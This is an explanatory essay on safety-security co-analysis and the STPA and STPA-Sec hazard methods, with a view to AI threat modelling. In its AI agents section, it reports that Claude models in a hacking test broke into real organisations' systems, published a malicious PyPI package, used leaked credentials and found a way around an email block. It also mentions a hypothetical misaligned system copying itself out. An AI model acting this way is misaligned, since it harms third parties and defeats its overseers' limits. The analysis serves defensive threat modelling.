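# Analysing Accidents, Attacks and AI Agent Behaviour Together: Safety and Security Co-Analysis as a Model for AI Threat Modelling

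## Why are accidents and attacks usually analysed separately, and what falls between them?

Safety and security co-analysis is an engineering practice in which the people responsible for a hazardous system examine accidental and deliberate causes of harm in one analysis, or in two that exchange results. Engineers have applied it mainly to transport, power supply and chemical plants, where computers now control machinery that can injure people and outsiders can reach those computers through networks. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović et al., 2017) gives as a typical case a cyber-attack in the Polish city of Łódź that derailed four trams and injured 12 people. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected 30 substations of the Ukrainian power grid and left 80,000 customers without electricity (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016, *Security-Informed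 Safety*).

Both events were attacks with the physical consequences of an accident. Yet safety and security have traditionally had separate regulations, standards and engineering cultures. Artificial intelligence now raises a related problem, because a careless engineer, a malicious user and the AI system itself can all contribute to the same harmful event.

### The basic terms

In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by unintended events. A smoke alarm is a safety measure because it warns of accidental fires. Security is protection against harm that someone causes on purpose, so the lock on a front door is a security measure. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable, such as a death in the family. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A house whose front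 door can't be opened from inside without a key is in a hazardous state even when there is no fire, because a fire could trap and kill the occupants.

A threat is someone with the intent and the ability to do harm, such as a burglar active in the area. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. For example, a householder might write down that a thief could climb onto the shed and enter through the bathroom window while the family is on holiday. Co-analysis of the same house considers fire and theft together, because the lock that keeps a thief out may also trap the family in a fire. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* (Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, 2021) uses this locked door as its standard example of a conflict between the two fields.

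Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm rather than by intention. For them, safety means protecting the environment from the system, and security means protecting the system from the environment. The two distinctions usually agree, but they classify a flood that ruins a substation differently. It is a safety matter by intention, because nobody intended it, and a security matter by direction, because the harm runs from the environment to the system. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, describe both distinctions and add that many languages have a single word for the two ideas. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both, argues that engineers need separate terms because they can only analyse the relations between safety and security if they can first tell them apart.

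AI researchers use "safety" and "security" differently from engineers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they use "security" only for resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack on the system or a leak of its source code. If a person talks a chatbot into helping with a weapon, that is therefore a safety problem by the report's definition but a security problem by the engineering one. The engineering definitions are more useful for co-analysis because they distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, which lets analysts ask how the two interact.

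### How the two professions grew apart

The separation is partly historical. Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe how the energy, chemical and transport industries built their safety rules and institutions from experience of earlier incidents. Until the end of the Cold War, security mostly meant defending the state against foreign powers, and civilian companies had to deal with it only to the extent that they contributed to military defence. Attention then moved towards sabotage and terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments imposed new security duties on industries that already had mature safety departments, and the United States created the Transportation Security Administration. As a result, airport security screeners and safety staff still have different training, use different technology and follow different regulations.

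Differences in daily work also separate the two professions. A safety engineer draws on records of past failures, analyses a design that will stay largely fixed, and presents the result to a certifying body. A security engineer faces opponents who change their methods, and must keep repairing a product after it is sold. Johnson and Kelly (2019) observe in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that several major security patches can come out in less time than a team would need for one existing joint analysis.

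The two groups also treat information differently. Safety specialists value openness, because one airline can learn from another's near miss, while security specialists often have good reason to keep information secret. Johnson and Kelly point out that a certification file explaining in detail why a system is safe also gives an attacker a blueprint of its weak points. Menon and Vidalis compare safety and security legislation and find that safety law concentrates on preventing accidents, while much of security law deals with detection and forensics. Their explanation is that people usually notice an accident at once, whereas an intruder can remain in a network unseen for a long time.

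In a chapter of the volume that Bieder and Pettersen Gould edited, David Brooks and Michael Coole compared what safety and security practitioners are expected to know. They found common ground only at an abstract level, and they predict that the two occupations will diverge further as each seeks recognition as a profession. However, they compared corporate security with workplace health and safety, so their findings are weaker evidence about safety and security engineers who work on the same system, such as brakes or reactor controls.

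### Three hurdles to joining them

Stoelinga and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Twente, name three hurdles that have held back the integration of safety and security analysis: user intention, dynamics and risk quantification.

User intention is the plainest of them. Safety analysis assumes that operators want the system to work and that things go wrong by chance or error, whereas security analysis assumes an intelligent opponent. This affects how the probabilities of failure are combined. Suppose that a plant has two protective devices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are out of order is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But an attacker who has worked out how to disable one device may disable the other in the same way and at the same time. The chance of losing both is then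 the probability that the first is down multiplied by the probability that the second is down *given* that the first is, and this second probability may be close to 1. Netkachova and Bloomfield therefore list the independence of safety barriers among the claims that need fresh scrutiny when security is considered.

Safety and security also differ in their dynamics, or how they change over time. Safety analysis is often static, because engineers find and solve the problems while they design the system. Security requires constant defence against vulnerabilities that nobody knew about at the design stage. A controller designed to last thirty years may outlive its original protection as attackers improve. Each security fix then changes a design that has already been certified as safe.

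Stoelinga and colleagues describe risk quantification as a major open problem. A manufacturer with records of ten thousand valves can estimate how often the next one will stick. Records of past break-ins are much less useful for predicting future ones because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies, so security decisions often rest on subjective estimates. Johnson and Kelly add that the two fields do not share an accepted definition of risk. Safety engineers usually combine severity with likelihood, while security engineers also consider factors such as the attacker's motivation.

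The contrast is less sharp than the list suggests. Johnson and Kelly also note that new safety-critical systems, whether or not anyone attacks them, often lack previous data and contain interactions that their builders poorly understand. Failure statistics are most useful for familiar hardware in familiar surroundings, and a growing share of safety work involves neither.

### Three ways of combining the fields

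Engineers who accept that accidents and attacks interact can analyse them with one unified method, two methods that exchange results, or two methods run separately. Separate analysis is the traditional approach and does not count as co-analysis. Its main defect is that engineers discover conflicts between safety and security late, when changing the design is expensive. It also leaves the safety argument incomplete. Netkachova and Bloomfield maintain that a safety argument cannot convince anyone if it ignores what an attacker could do to the system.

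A unified method analyses faults and attacks in the same procedure. Chockalingam and colleagues searched the literature for such methods and found seven that had been applied to at least one real case or example involving a control system. Five work in sequence, typically by completing a conventional safety analysis and then adding the attacks that could cause the same failures. The other two have no fixed order. All seven help an analyst identify risks, but only one extends to risk evaluation, where people compare the risks with their criteria and decide which to treat.

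Johnson and Kelly favour exchanging results, an approach they call independent co-assurance. The safety and security teams keep their own experts and procedures, and give each other the information they need at agreed synchronisation points. For example, if the security team finds that an intruder could forge a speed reading, the safety team checks which hazards depend on that reading. The case for this approach rests largely on the problems with unified methods. None had been widely adopted by 2019, which Johnson and Kelly attribute to the complexity of real projects. Joint workshops rely on everyone present being competent to judge both fields, and security teams are often too small to send someone to every meeting.

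Keeping the analyses separate and exchanging results also has drawbacks. Clients may have to pay for assurance twice, which Netkachova and Bloomfield report they are unwilling to do. The exchange also works only if each team knows what to send and when, and Johnson and Kelly acknowledge that the field had no widely applied answer to that. They offered their framework as a possible solution, so the preference for exchange still rests on reasoning about how organisations behave, with little measurement to support it.

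### AI agents and the mixed pathway

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to act, often with little human supervision. It may write files, run programs, use websites or delegate work to other agents. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is an AI system's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Propensity means how often a system tends to behave in a given way under given conditions, as distinct from whether it can. For example, a driver whose car can exceed the speed limit may have a high or low propensity to speed on an empty road at night. Propensity does not fit neatly into either safety or security analysis. Testers can estimate it by running the same situation many times, much as they would measure a valve's failure rate, but the result may change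 with the situation, as a person's conduct does.

Researchers commonly sort AI risks by who, if anyone, intended the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It adds mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will do harm, and structural risks, where no single party is at fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar division into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Of the risks that could be classified, it attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The remaining 21% (the figures are rounded) were risks that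 arise from interaction between the two or have no clear source. These percentages describe what authors have written about, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

Shah and colleagues sort risks this way to group those that call for similar countermeasures, and blocking a malicious customer does require different tools from restraining a misaligned model. They acknowledge that their areas overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. For such cases they recommend applying the measures for each component, and they leave measures specific to the combination to future work. Slattery and colleagues likewise found that existing frameworks seldom explain how human decisions and AI behaviour interact.

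Human misuse, an agent's own choices, and accident can each contribute to harm. Separate analyses can miss mixed pathways, which are routes to harm that need at least two of these contributions. If each contribution is harmless alone, three specialists who each examine one of them may all report that nothing is wrong.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left internet access open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to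 enter a security vendor's database.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, or accidents. In a fuller assessment in September, it reclassified the behaviour as misalignment, having concluded that the models had discounted plain evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. The outcome depended on both an accident and the models' choices. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened had the test environments been isolated as intended, and Mythos 5 stood down in reruns that gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Human misuse played no part, since nobody involved wished to harm the victims. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These figures measure the models' propensity to act this way, and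 Anthropic warns that uncertainty about the test setup makes them hard to interpret.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, is the leading candidate for covering misuse, an agent's choices and accidents in a single analysis. Its users start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the failures of control that could cause them, without first having to settle whether anyone intended the harm. This order suits the PyPI incident, where the diagnosis changed between July and September but the damage to the victims did not. The problems of intention, dynamics and quantification remain. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent can look for a way around an obstacle. When Mythos 5 failed to get the phone number it needed to register an email address, it looked for an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and found one.

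## How does STPA find hazards, step by step?

STPA rests on a theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. According to STAMP, losses come from inadequate control. A dangerous system has to stay within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a tank. Pilots, software, maintenance schedules and regulators help to enforce these constraints. If enforcement is inadequate, a loss can occur even when every part of the system works as its designers intended.

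Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from Washington State's car ferries in their STPA handbook. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, but the requirement wrongly treated all movement with the engine off as theft.

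Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which each event directly causes the next. In an example from Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, a DC-10 airliner's cargo door failed, the cabin floor collapsed, the hydraulics failed and the aircraft crashed. Engineers using these methods look for a link to break, for instance by strengthening the door, and they can calculate the probability of the whole chain from the probabilities of the separate failures. This works well for machinery whose parts fail randomly and independently, but software and people don't fail that way, and the calculated figures can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of the Boeing 787's batteries expected one to vent in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Analysts also have to choose where a chain starts. In a 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing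 association, Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google ask whether a server outage begins when the servers go offline, when someone introduces the bug, or when someone first automates the task.

STAMP still covers accidents that a broken part sets off, as one kind of inadequate control among several. Analysts use STPA to look for all these kinds of inadequate control before an accident happens. Its four steps can all be shown with a simple example, the doors of a passenger train.

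### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in the system which outcomes they cannot accept. For the train doors, the main loss is the death or injury of a passenger.

The analysts then list the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss together with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". The train doors have at least these hazards:

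- The doors are open while the train is moving, or while it stands away from a platform and there is no emergency.
- The doors press on a person in the doorway.
- Passengers cannot leave a stopped train in an emergency.

An open door on a moving train is a hazard even when the carriage is empty, because analysts assume the worst-case environment. Likewise, a front door that needs a key from inside is a hazard even when there is no fire. Designers can control whether the train door is open but not where passengers stand, so analysts describe the hazard as the open door. A system can also stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone is hurt, which gives people a chance to notice and correct it.

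"The door sensor is broken" is only one possible cause of an open door, so it does not belong on the list. An analyst who wrote it down at this stage might overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise describing the state of the whole system and keeping to about seven to ten hazards.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving". They can also add constraints for when prevention fails. If a door opens on a moving train, for example, the system must detect it and respond in time to prevent injury. Analysts don't yet specify an alarm or an automatic brake, because choosing a device early may rule out a better one.

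### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe a train door system in which a software controller sends "open" and "close" commands to an actuator, which moves the door. One sensor reports the door's position and status, and others report where the train is and whether there is an emergency. A fuller diagram would place the driver above the controller, and the railway company and its regulator above the driver.

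Every controller has a process model, which is its estimate of the state of what it controls. In a person this is a mental picture, and in software it is a set of stored values. The door controller in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* has a process model with two variables, whether the train is moving and whether it is aligned with a platform. The emergency signal adds a third. The controller applies a rule to these values to choose a command.

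The diagram shows only the commands and reports that the designers intend. Analysts do not assume that anyone will obey the commands or that the reports will be accurate. Even so, drawing it can expose a flaw before the analysis proper begins. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a diagram with just four boxes that immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

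The quality of the diagram depends on the analyst, and two competent teams may draw the same train differently and reach different findings. Too much detail makes the diagram unmanageable, and too little hides the interactions that matter. Holthaus found it very hard to teach the right level of detail in a two-day workshop, and most people who attended a later three-day course did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

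### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. For example, a train's door controller has to open the doors at a platform, but opening them between stations is dangerous. A complete description therefore states the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the circumstances.

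| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the train door controller | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller withholds a command that safety requires | It does not open the doors when the train has stopped and a carriage is on fire | Passengers cannot leave in an emergency |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | It opens all the doors when the last carriage has stopped short of the platform | Doors are open away from a platform |
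| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It opens the doors in response to a passenger's request after the train has begun to pull away | Doors are open on a moving train |
| The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long | It keeps pushing the doors shut after they have met a passenger's arm | Doors press on a person |

Analysts can search for dangerous circumstances systematically by listing every combination of values in the process model. Three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Opening the doors is hazardous in the four where the train is moving and in the one where it is stopped away from a platform with no emergency. Failing to open them is hazardous in the two where the train is stopped and there is an emergency. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, so ten such variables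 give 1,024. This is one reason analysts start with a coarse diagram and add detail only where they need it.

Analysts can turn each entry in the table into a design requirement, such as "the controller must not open doors that are away from a platform unless there is an emergency", before they ask why a controller would behave in these ways.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes what can cause an unsafe control action or prevent a safe command from taking effect. In *STPA for Software Systems*, a talk at a public engineering conference, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) advise analysts to look for causes in the controller's decision, the feedback it receives, the path that carries its command, and the process it controls.

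In the door example, the controller opens the doors when the last carriage has stopped short of the platform because its process model wrongly holds the value "at a platform" for the whole train. This could happen if the position sensor detects the front of the train and the designers assumed trains of six carriages, but the railway is running eight today. The sensor would report the position correctly, the software would follow its rule and the actuator would work, but a passenger at the back could step out and fall onto the track. A more reliable sensor would not help. The controller needs data on the train's length or on which doors are beside the platform.

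Delayed feedback can explain why the doors open after the train has begun to pull away. Suppose the speed reading reaches the controller two seconds late. The train starts to move, and one second later a passenger presses the door button. The latest reading still shows a stationary train, so the controller opens the doors. The reading was accurate when the sensor took it, but the delay has made the controller's process model out of date. The designers could have the controller treat the speed as unknown when the reading is old and keep the doors shut, or they could prevent the train from moving until the doors have locked.

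A safe command can also fail to take effect. The controller may command the doors to close while ice in one door's track holds it open. If the driver knows only that the controller sent the command, the train may leave with that door open. The driver needs confirmation from the door itself that it has closed.

A significant outage at Google in 2021 involved two feedback faults. A program automatically cut the computing resources reserved for services that used less than their share. According to the USENIX article, it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, following its rule, scheduled a cut. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system did not notify anyone of the pending cut. The service ran in a hazardous state for weeks until the cut took effect and caused the outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss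 observe that software designers often understand the feedback in their systems less well than the commands.

Finding scenarios is the least structured part of the method. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), which reports an analysis for a competition between cooperating vehicles, describes this step as brainstorming that ended when nobody could think of more causes. The team had lists of common causes available and was otherwise satisfied with STPA. Klein and colleagues' method gives more guidance. Analysts choose one unsafe control action and one item of feedback, assume the feedback is either right or wrong, and ask the system's engineers how the unsafe action could still happen. The answers still come from people, who may miss something.

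For the same reason, no team can prove that its list of scenarios is complete. A proof would need a formal model of the whole system, including the people who run it. But STPA traces each scenario back through an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can see which branches of the analysis look sparse.

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson's stated aim is to design a safe system, not to predict how likely a loss is. Teams with a limited budget must still decide what to fix first. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein explains that accurate probabilities are very hard to obtain without many samples. The Google Maps team instead considers how many ways a scenario could occur and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. Snover calls this a departure from MIT's approach, in which nuclear plant engineers would have to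 deal with every scenario. Ranking by cost is practical for a map service, but it may favour cheap repairs for very unlikely events.

### How well STPA performs

The best-known figures from the software industry come from a pilot at Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account of it by Falzone and Thomas; Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". People committed to the method made this judgement in hindsight, and no second team tried another method for comparison. Still, the pilot shows that a small team can get useful results from a large software system.

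Google has since used STPA on designs that had not yet been built, so the analysts could not rely on hindsight. One was a program to keep road closures on Google Maps up to date. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and send only the differences to the map. If an update failed, the next comparison would find no difference, and the closure would never appear. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 26 engineer-hours. They emphasise that no component failed, which slightly overstates the case, since the scenario starts with a failed update. But the design would have turned a temporary fault into a permanent error, and the engineers who reviewed it had been ready to approve it.

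Direct comparisons with older methods are more informative, but most come from Leveson, who invented STPA, and her colleagues, so they are not independent. Leveson (2003) found an early version of STPA more complete than a fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In 2014 her group compared STPA with the aircraft industry's standard assessment process on a wheel brake system, and reported that STPA found hazards involving software and human operators that the standard process had omitted.

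Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, where a member of their research group was developing software for STPA. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider what would happen if each component failed. The groups applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the software safety requirements in each group's report.

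| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The students found more with STPA, and the differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. But each method's average comes from only three group reports, and the participants were beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of real problems that a method finds. Here the three values add up to 100%, which suggests that they divide up everything the students wrote down, and they do not measure how many real hazards any group missed.

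A test by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the American power industry, addressed that problem. Leveson reports that EPRI gave several teams the same design for a nuclear plant safety system. Experts applied fault trees, FMEA and other established methods, while two students spent two weeks on STPA. The teams learned only after submitting their results that a plant with this design had suffered a serious event. Only the students using STPA had identified the scenario. Because the teams could not have tailored their answers to the event, this is stronger evidence than a count of findings, but it is still a single event, and the account comes from Leveson.

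Her report on a ship positioning system for the US Navy records a similar outcome. STPA produced scenarios that fault trees and FMEA had missed, but the people responsible did not act on them. Within two months of entering service, a ship with the system ran into a submarine in a way the STPA team had described.

Sources disagree on whether STPA takes less time than traditional methods. Leveson and Thomas maintain that it takes much less time and money, and Leveson's slides put the difference at orders of magnitude. In the Stuttgart experiment, however, STPA was the slowest of the three methods, taking 32% longer than fault trees. The students had only two hours of training in each method and analysed small systems, so experienced teams on large projects may get different results. Google reports a few engineer-weeks per STPA analysis but gives no figure for a fault tree of the same system,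 so its data can't show which method is faster.

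## How does STPA-Sec add attackers, and what does it miss?

In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson extended STPA from accidents to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec. They observed that the job of security specialists, like that of safety specialists, is to prevent losses. They proposed that security analysts focus less on the attacker and more on the weaknesses in the system that let an attacker cause a loss.

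In STPA-Sec, a team of security, operations and domain experts lists the losses and hazards, draws the control structure and identifies unsafe control actions, just as it would for accidents. The team considers deliberate causes only in the last step, when it writes loss scenarios. There it asks how an unsafe control action could result from error or breakdown, and also how someone could cause it on purpose.

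Security analysts usually work in the opposite order. Six of the seven established methods reviewed in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) start with possible threats. This works well against familiar attacks, because analysts can draw on databases and experience, but they have little of either for new kinds of system. A team using STPA-Sec first identifies which commands could cause a loss, so it can then look only for attacks that would produce those commands. This narrower search saves work but also explains much of what the method misses.

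### Stuxnet as an example

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The centrifuges separate uranium by spinning at very high speed, and they break if they spin too fast. Leveson uses the case to illustrate STPA-Sec in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*. The loss is damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard is that they spin too fast. The constraint is that they must never exceed their maximum speed. The unsafe control action is a command to increase speed when they are already at the maximum.

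In Leveson's loss scenario, the controller gives that command because its process model is wrong. Suppose a centrifuge is spinning at its maximum of 1,000 revolutions per second, but the controller receives a reading of 900 and, following its rule, increases the speed. The false reading could come from a worn sensor or from an intruder who forged it. The command and the damage are the same in both cases, so analysts can complete the first three steps without mentioning an intruder.

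Leveson suggests an analogue speed gauge and a mechanical limiter that prevents excessive speed. Neither depends on knowing whether the digital reading is faulty or forged. A second digital sensor on the same network would help against wear, but not against an intruder who can forge both readings. Analysts who skipped deliberate causes might therefore choose a remedy that works only against accidents.

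The real malware instead altered the program inside the industrial controllers, which then set harmful speeds regardless of the sensor readings. A mechanical limiter could still have prevented the centrifuges from overspeeding, whereas a gauge could only have warned the staff. A single unsafe control action can have several deliberate causes that need different defences, and the analysts have to think of them all.

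### Tests against attackers

In 2014 Young and Leveson expected a formal comparison of STPA-Sec with red teams using conventional techniques to be complete by that spring. A red team plays the attacker to expose weaknesses. Young and Leveson do not appear to have published a result. In the lecture with the Stuxnet example, Leveson refers to hundreds of evaluations of STPA but does not describe one against a red team.

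The method spread anyway. According to the Sustainability Leaders Network's biographical page *William Young*, the US Air Force made a modified version its baseline method for new cyber defence teams and requires all its cyber professionals to learn it. Yu et al. list applications to a gas turbine, an autonomous space system, reconnaissance drones and mining machinery. These cases are evidence that people can use STPA-Sec on many kinds of system, but they do not measure how many attacks its users miss.

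The closest substitute for the missing comparison is a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a scenario in which one person, working through an AI agent, supervises a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. A Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A Red team with incomplete knowledge of the design planned attacks with a modified version of the method, choosing the losses it wanted to cause and working out which unsafe control actions would lead to them.

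Red devised 21 attacks, and Blue had anticipated 10 of them. Three attacks succeeded and seven succeeded in part. Red planned to disguise its troops as friendly forces, but this failed because Blue had given the friendly forces coded visual tags. One of the successful attacks worked because the drones automatically left their route to investigate anything ambiguous. Red could create ambiguous signals in one place and enter at another, and Blue had no defence against this. No component has to fail for this attack to work, so it resembles the accidents that STPA is supposed to be good at finding.

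Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. In their exercise, the defenders anticipated about half of the attacks. The researchers cannot tell whether another method would have done better, because both teams used the same theory and no third team used a conventional one. Some outcomes also remain uncertain. One plan relied on printed patterns that make image-recognition software overlook a person, and the researchers decided that only a practical trial could show whether it would work.

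A disappointing result may also reflect poor execution. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of an STPA project whose initial results were poor. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but omitted most of the activities that J3307, a standard for the method, requires. It had no formal training and no experienced facilitator. A fair trial of STPA-Sec would need to check how well participants carried out the method, because otherwise its defenders could blame them for any failure.

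### Repairs to the search for deliberate causes

In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) applied STPA-Sec to a hybrid car's battery management system, which has to keep voltage and current within limits because exceeding them may damage the battery. They found several shortcomings in the method. According to Yu et al., one was that it gave analysts too little guidance on how to find deliberate causes.

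They responded with guide words, short prompts for analysts to consider at each part of the control loop. Examples are tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and intentional congestion of the feedback path. For a battery charger, these could lead an analyst to imagine an intruder who alters the voltage reading, replaces the charging program, or floods the car's internal network so that readings arrive late. The prompt about a manipulated algorithm also covers what Stuxnet did to the centrifuge controllers.

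Schmittner and colleagues report that their changes improved the identification of high-level security scenarios. They evaluated the changes on another battery management system, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of system. Still, guide words take little effort to add, and other researchers have since used them.

STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines STPA and STPA-Sec. Yu et al. credit it with two additions. Analysts write security constraints alongside the safety constraints, so they can include security requirements unrelated to safety. They also map the abstract control structure onto real components. For instance, an arrow from a controller to a charger might correspond to a wireless module, and a security specialist can then look up that module's known weaknesses.

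*A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (Howard, 2019) presents Security-Enhanced STPA, which adds a separate step for attackers. Analysts mark the points on the control structure where someone could interfere, then describe possible adversaries and derive requirements from what each could do. This step comes after the analysis of control actions and before the search for their causes.

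Howard developed the method through two case studies. The first, on a smart electricity meter, originally had no step for adversaries. Howard found problems with its security analysis, went back to consider a fraudulent customer and a malicious insider, and then made the step a regular part of the second study, on drones. The drone study's adversaries included governments, activists, curious individuals and "unintentional adversaries". Under the usual engineering definition, the last group falls under safety, so the step for attackers also covered some accidents.

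Howard also expresses the requirements in Event-B, a mathematical notation that lets software help check whether a design satisfies them. This reduces reliance on expert reviewers, but analysts need training in formal methods, and complex requirements are difficult to express. Describing adversaries also means doing some of the work that Young and Leveson had hoped to postpone. Howard left industrial trials and a direct comparison with other co-analysis methods to future work, so it is still unclear whether the benefits justify the extra effort.

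### The autonomous boat study

In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) tested whether analysts would find more by adding established security methods to STPA-Sec, and whether they should analyse security before safety. Their test case was the Revolt, a three-metre, 1:20 scale model of a concept ship. The model was still under development and not yet fully autonomous.

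The researchers had already analysed the boat in 2018, first with STPA and then with STPA-Sec. They listed six kinds of loss: collision or grounding, fire or explosion, sinking, loss of cargo, mission failure, and loss of information. The control actions set the boat's position, speed and course and governed access to its systems. As in the train door example, they went through the combinations of process-model values to find unsafe control actions. They then used Schmittner and colleagues' guide words to look for attacks. In one scenario, someone jams the Wi-Fi connection, so a speed command from the shore arrives too late.

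In the 2019 study, the researchers tried five more methods and counted the threats each revealed that they had not found with STPA-Sec alone.

| Added method | What the analysts describe | Further threats | What the threats involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Where data enters, moves, is at rest and leaves | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse the system's functions | 2 | Data flow and encryption of communications |
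| Attack tree | An attacker's goal and the ways of reaching it | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business process model | The sequence of tasks in the boat's operation | 1 | An operator who records keystrokes to steal information about manoeuvres and cargo |
| Socio-technical security model | The goals of people and services, and the information they exchange | 0 | None |

Torkildson and colleagues recommend data flow diagrams, partly because analysts can easily derive them from the control structure. The counts are too small to rank the other methods. The nine threats may also not all be different, since the data flow diagram and the misuse cases both exposed problems with encryption. The researchers do not report how many threats STPA-Sec found by itself, so it is unclear whether five more is a large improvement.

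To test whether the order of the analyses mattered, the team drew a data flow diagram and looked for security threats before identifying unsafe control actions. They also included data that did not directly control the boat, which added connections missing from their earlier diagram, such as a 4G link. This revealed more communications that needed encryption, including messages between the boat's main computer and the microcontrollers for its motors and sensors, messages from the remote control, and data from the cameras. An attacker who compromised any of these could cause an unsafe control action.

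Torkildson and colleagues conclude that analysing security first reveals more safety risks, and they recommend repeating the security analysis after STPA. Their evidence that the order matters is weak. The earlier analysis had not used data flow diagrams, so the team changed the technique as well as the order, and they also knew the boat better the second time. The additional findings are a list of communications to protect, with no count of new unsafe control actions.

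This was also a single case, studied by one team. A better test would give several teams the same system and techniques, and have half of them start with security. The study does offer reasonable evidence for a narrower point, that mapping how data moved made the analysts notice connections they had left out when thinking about control.

### Information that leaks while every command is correct

Several of the threats that the boat team first overlooked involve someone reading data, which can happen without disturbing the boat. If a spy copies the cargo list from an unencrypted link, the boat still holds its course and arrives on time. No controller has given an unsafe command and every safe command has taken effect, so the procedure doesn't lead the analysts to the spy.

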